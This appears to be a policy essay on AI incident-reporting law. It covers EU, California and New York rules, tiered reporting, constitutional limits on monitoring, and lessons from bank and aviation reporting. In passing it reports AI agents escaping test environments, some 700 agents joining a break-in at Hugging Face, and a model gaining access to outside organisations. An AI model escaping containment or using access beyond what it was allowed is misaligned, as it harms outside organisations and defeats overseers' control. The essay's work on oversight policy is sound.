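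On August 29 the Commission confirmed that its AI Office had sent requests for information to leading developers. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. It is unclear whether these were part of the August round. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission has acted even though, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers still contest the Act's reach over such incidents.

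The quality of the first report matters less when officials can ask follow-up questions. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit power to demand more, so a company could comply with four sentences that tell officials almost nothing about how to prevent the next incident.

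### Whether the laws encourage silence or needless reports

SB 53 seems more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Its maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can be fined, while admitting an incident can cost far more. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

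The break-in caused most of this trouble, not the disclosure, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret once Hugging Face had found it. But when an incident stays within a company's own network, there is no outside victim to reveal it. SB 53 offers companies no immunity for reporting, and officials may forward a report to agencies that can investigate the company.

The summer's disclosures also suggest that a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence of safety. When KQED wrote about the break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that a model had escaped its test environment. Meta disclosed a similar case days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also includes incidents at Google. None of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered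 SB 53.

SB 53 has one safeguard against developers failing to report incidents. A developer may not punish safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel. A manager who hides an incident therefore risks having staff report it. But the protection is limited because the danger has to arise from a catastrophic risk, and many serious incidents will not meet that standard.

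New York's law will put slightly more pressure on developers to report. Its 72-hour deadline can start running once a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, before it has finished investigating. A lawyer who is still unsure on the third day will probably advise the company to report, since it can amend the report later. But most incidents still fall outside the law's narrow definition, so this should affect only a few borderline cases.

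The EU's rules most closely resemble the conditions that led banks to report defensively. The terms are vague, the deadlines are short, and a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $600 million. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face may have been partly defensive, but it was still useful because it concerned a major incident. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A company that filed purely out of fear would presumably have reported both incidents.

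Even defensive reports would be manageable at present because so few companies have to file. If ten developers each sent California two doubtful reports a week, the state would receive about 1,000 a year, or four every working day, which one or two analysts could read. California also lets the public report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Public reports could become numerous, but officials have to review only the developers' reports.

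This could change if lawmakers widened the definition without deciding how to count incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Under a law that required a report whenever an agent gained unauthorised access, the attack could count as one incident or as 700. Dutch banks already disagree about whether to count a fraud made up of many payments once or many times. As companies run more agents, requiring one report per cause, with a list of everything affected, would prevent many duplicate reports.

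OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which would reduce the advantage developers gain by not looking for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, in one expert's view, the cost of the requirement could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. This possible effect is a reason to check the details of the proposal, but not to reject it.

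### Sorting incidents by severity and by trend

A single threshold forces lawmakers to choose between missing near misses and demanding full reports on minor failures. Arnold and Llerena would instead match the burden to the seriousness of the incident:

- The most severe incidents would need a rapid report, because police or other authorities may have to act.
- For others, including some like the Hugging Face break-in, a company could send a short notice at once and the details after it had dealt with the problem.
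- Less urgent findings about unreleased models could go into periodic reports, which authorities could receive in anonymous, combined form.

They would also require reports on events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure, even if nobody has been harmed. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident without anyone having to settle whether the agents meant to deceive. A regulator would need the power to revise the list, since an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028.

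The EU's code already gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Officials therefore get the most urgent cases first, but only if companies classify them honestly. The authority should classify the reports again itself, since Italian banks' ratings of their own reports seemed least reliable just after supervisors had criticised them.

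Mengesha and colleagues sort types of incident by trend instead of severity. Their method separates the amount of harm from exposure, meaning how many people or systems could have suffered it. Suppose reported cases of some harm double from 100 to 200 while use triples from 1 billion conversations to 3 billion. The rate falls from 100 to about 67 cases per billion conversations, so they would call the trend "mitigating". If the rate and use both rose, they would call it "escalating", meaning that it needs urgent attention. When the data are too poor to decide, the method gives no answer.

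Their example of chatbots and self-harm shows why such restraint is needed. They searched a public incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries represented two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. But there were only 12 entries in 2025, and three of them, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, summarised many cases. Those three probably account for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous.

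California's yearly summaries could mislead in the same way. A rise from two reports to six could mean that models failed more often, that companies used them more, or that lawyers became more cautious. The state could help readers interpret the change by publishing how many developers reported and roughly how much they used their models. But there are so few developers that even an anonymised description may reveal which company it concerns.

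### Borrowing from bank records and child-abuse reports

None of these incident laws would normally cover a case where a user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon but gets none. In March 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, published a proposal for such cases. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) considers two existing US laws as possible templates and would limit any new reporting duty to the most serious misuse, especially biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

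The first precedent is section 2258A, which requires companies to report child abuse material but not to search for it. A similar law could require AI developers to report attempts at catastrophic misuse to a central body, which could warn other developers in case a banned user moves to their models. But a company could avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it. De Mello Barreto warns that developers might even choose designs that prevent them from looking, such as models that run on a user's own device or methods that compute on encrypted data. Meta's encrypted messages are an earlier example of such a design, since Meta can't read them.

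This warning is worth taking seriously, but the effect may be small for the largest developers. They already monitor users to protect their reputation and their models, and they cannot easily move a powerful model from their own computers to a phone. The incentive matters more for smaller companies that have not yet built any monitoring.

The second model is the record-keeping part of the Bank Secrecy Act. Developers would keep certain records of high-risk use, and investigators could get them only through a legal process such as a warrant. The proposal does not discuss one advantage of this model, which is that developers that only keep records do not have to decide whether a user is suspicious enough to report, so they have less reason to send weak reports to protect themselves. But the records might go unread while someone prepared an attack, so record-keeping cannot replace urgent referrals.

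The proposal also lists possible safeguards:

- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Developers could not send conversations in bulk if the software had not flagged them.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it.
- Police could not use the data to pursue lesser crimes.
- An independent board would check that monitoring did not gradually expand.
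- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

If people could sue developers over careless reports, developers would have a reason to hold back weak ones. Banks don't have this reason to the same degree, because they have legal immunity from most such lawsuits. However, developers might also hold back good reports. A law could reduce that risk by protecting companies that followed a reasonable procedure, even if their suspicion proved wrong.

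### Why Congress cannot simply order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service by choice. But if the government orders or strongly encourages the search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. A law that made developers scan every conversation could then defeat its own purpose, because a court might exclude the evidence at an offender's trial.

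Section 2258A has survived such challenges because it does not require companies to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If lawmakers require AI developers only to report what they find in users' conversations, they may discourage developers from looking, but requiring developers to search those conversations may be unconstitutional.

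Record-keeping has a stronger precedent in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the Act withstand the challenge: the government needed a legal process to get the records, the rules covered particular kinds of transaction, and they had a clear connection to law enforcement. In two later cases, the Court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial.

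Conversations with a chatbot may get more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant for a phone's past locations, even though the phone company holds them. The court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid producing them. Conversations can be more revealing than locations, since users may describe their fears, illnesses and relationships. Their reach has also grown greatly since de Mello Barreto wrote. The case for protection is weaker on the third factor, because people still choose what to type, but it will become stronger if they need AI tools to do their jobs.

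This limit mainly affects monitoring of users. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models in development. Under that requirement, a company would be watching its own agents on its own computers, which is much less likely to count as a search of anyone else. So lawmakers can probably require companies to look for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, even if they cannot require them to read every customer's messages.

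### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have had to get people to admit failures before anyone dies. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although accidents and crimes are excluded.

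Many pilots presumably file to protect themselves, so this system has defensive reporting too. But the pilot describes a mistake that really happened and knows more about it than anyone else, while a bank filing defensively passes on a doubt about somebody else's payment. NASA's analysts can also call the pilot to ask what happened before they remove the name from the report. They warn people who can fix a hazard and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads the reports.

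Denmark provides some evidence that protection encourages reporting. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report incidents, promised them confidentiality and immunity from punishment in most cases, and made failure to report an offence. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group. The increase was too large and sudden to be explained by more incidents alone. The figures do not show how much of it came from immunity and how much from the new duty, or how many of the reports led to improvements.

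Copying this system for AI would be harder. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not hide its identity. Prompt reporting alone also shouldn't excuse a company from paying for damage to others. The protection could instead cover near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but harms nobody. A developer would send the details within a few days to a neutral body that could warn other developers but not impose fines. OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have been a good candidate for such a report. A warning about it might have led Anthropic and Meta to examine their own tests sooner.
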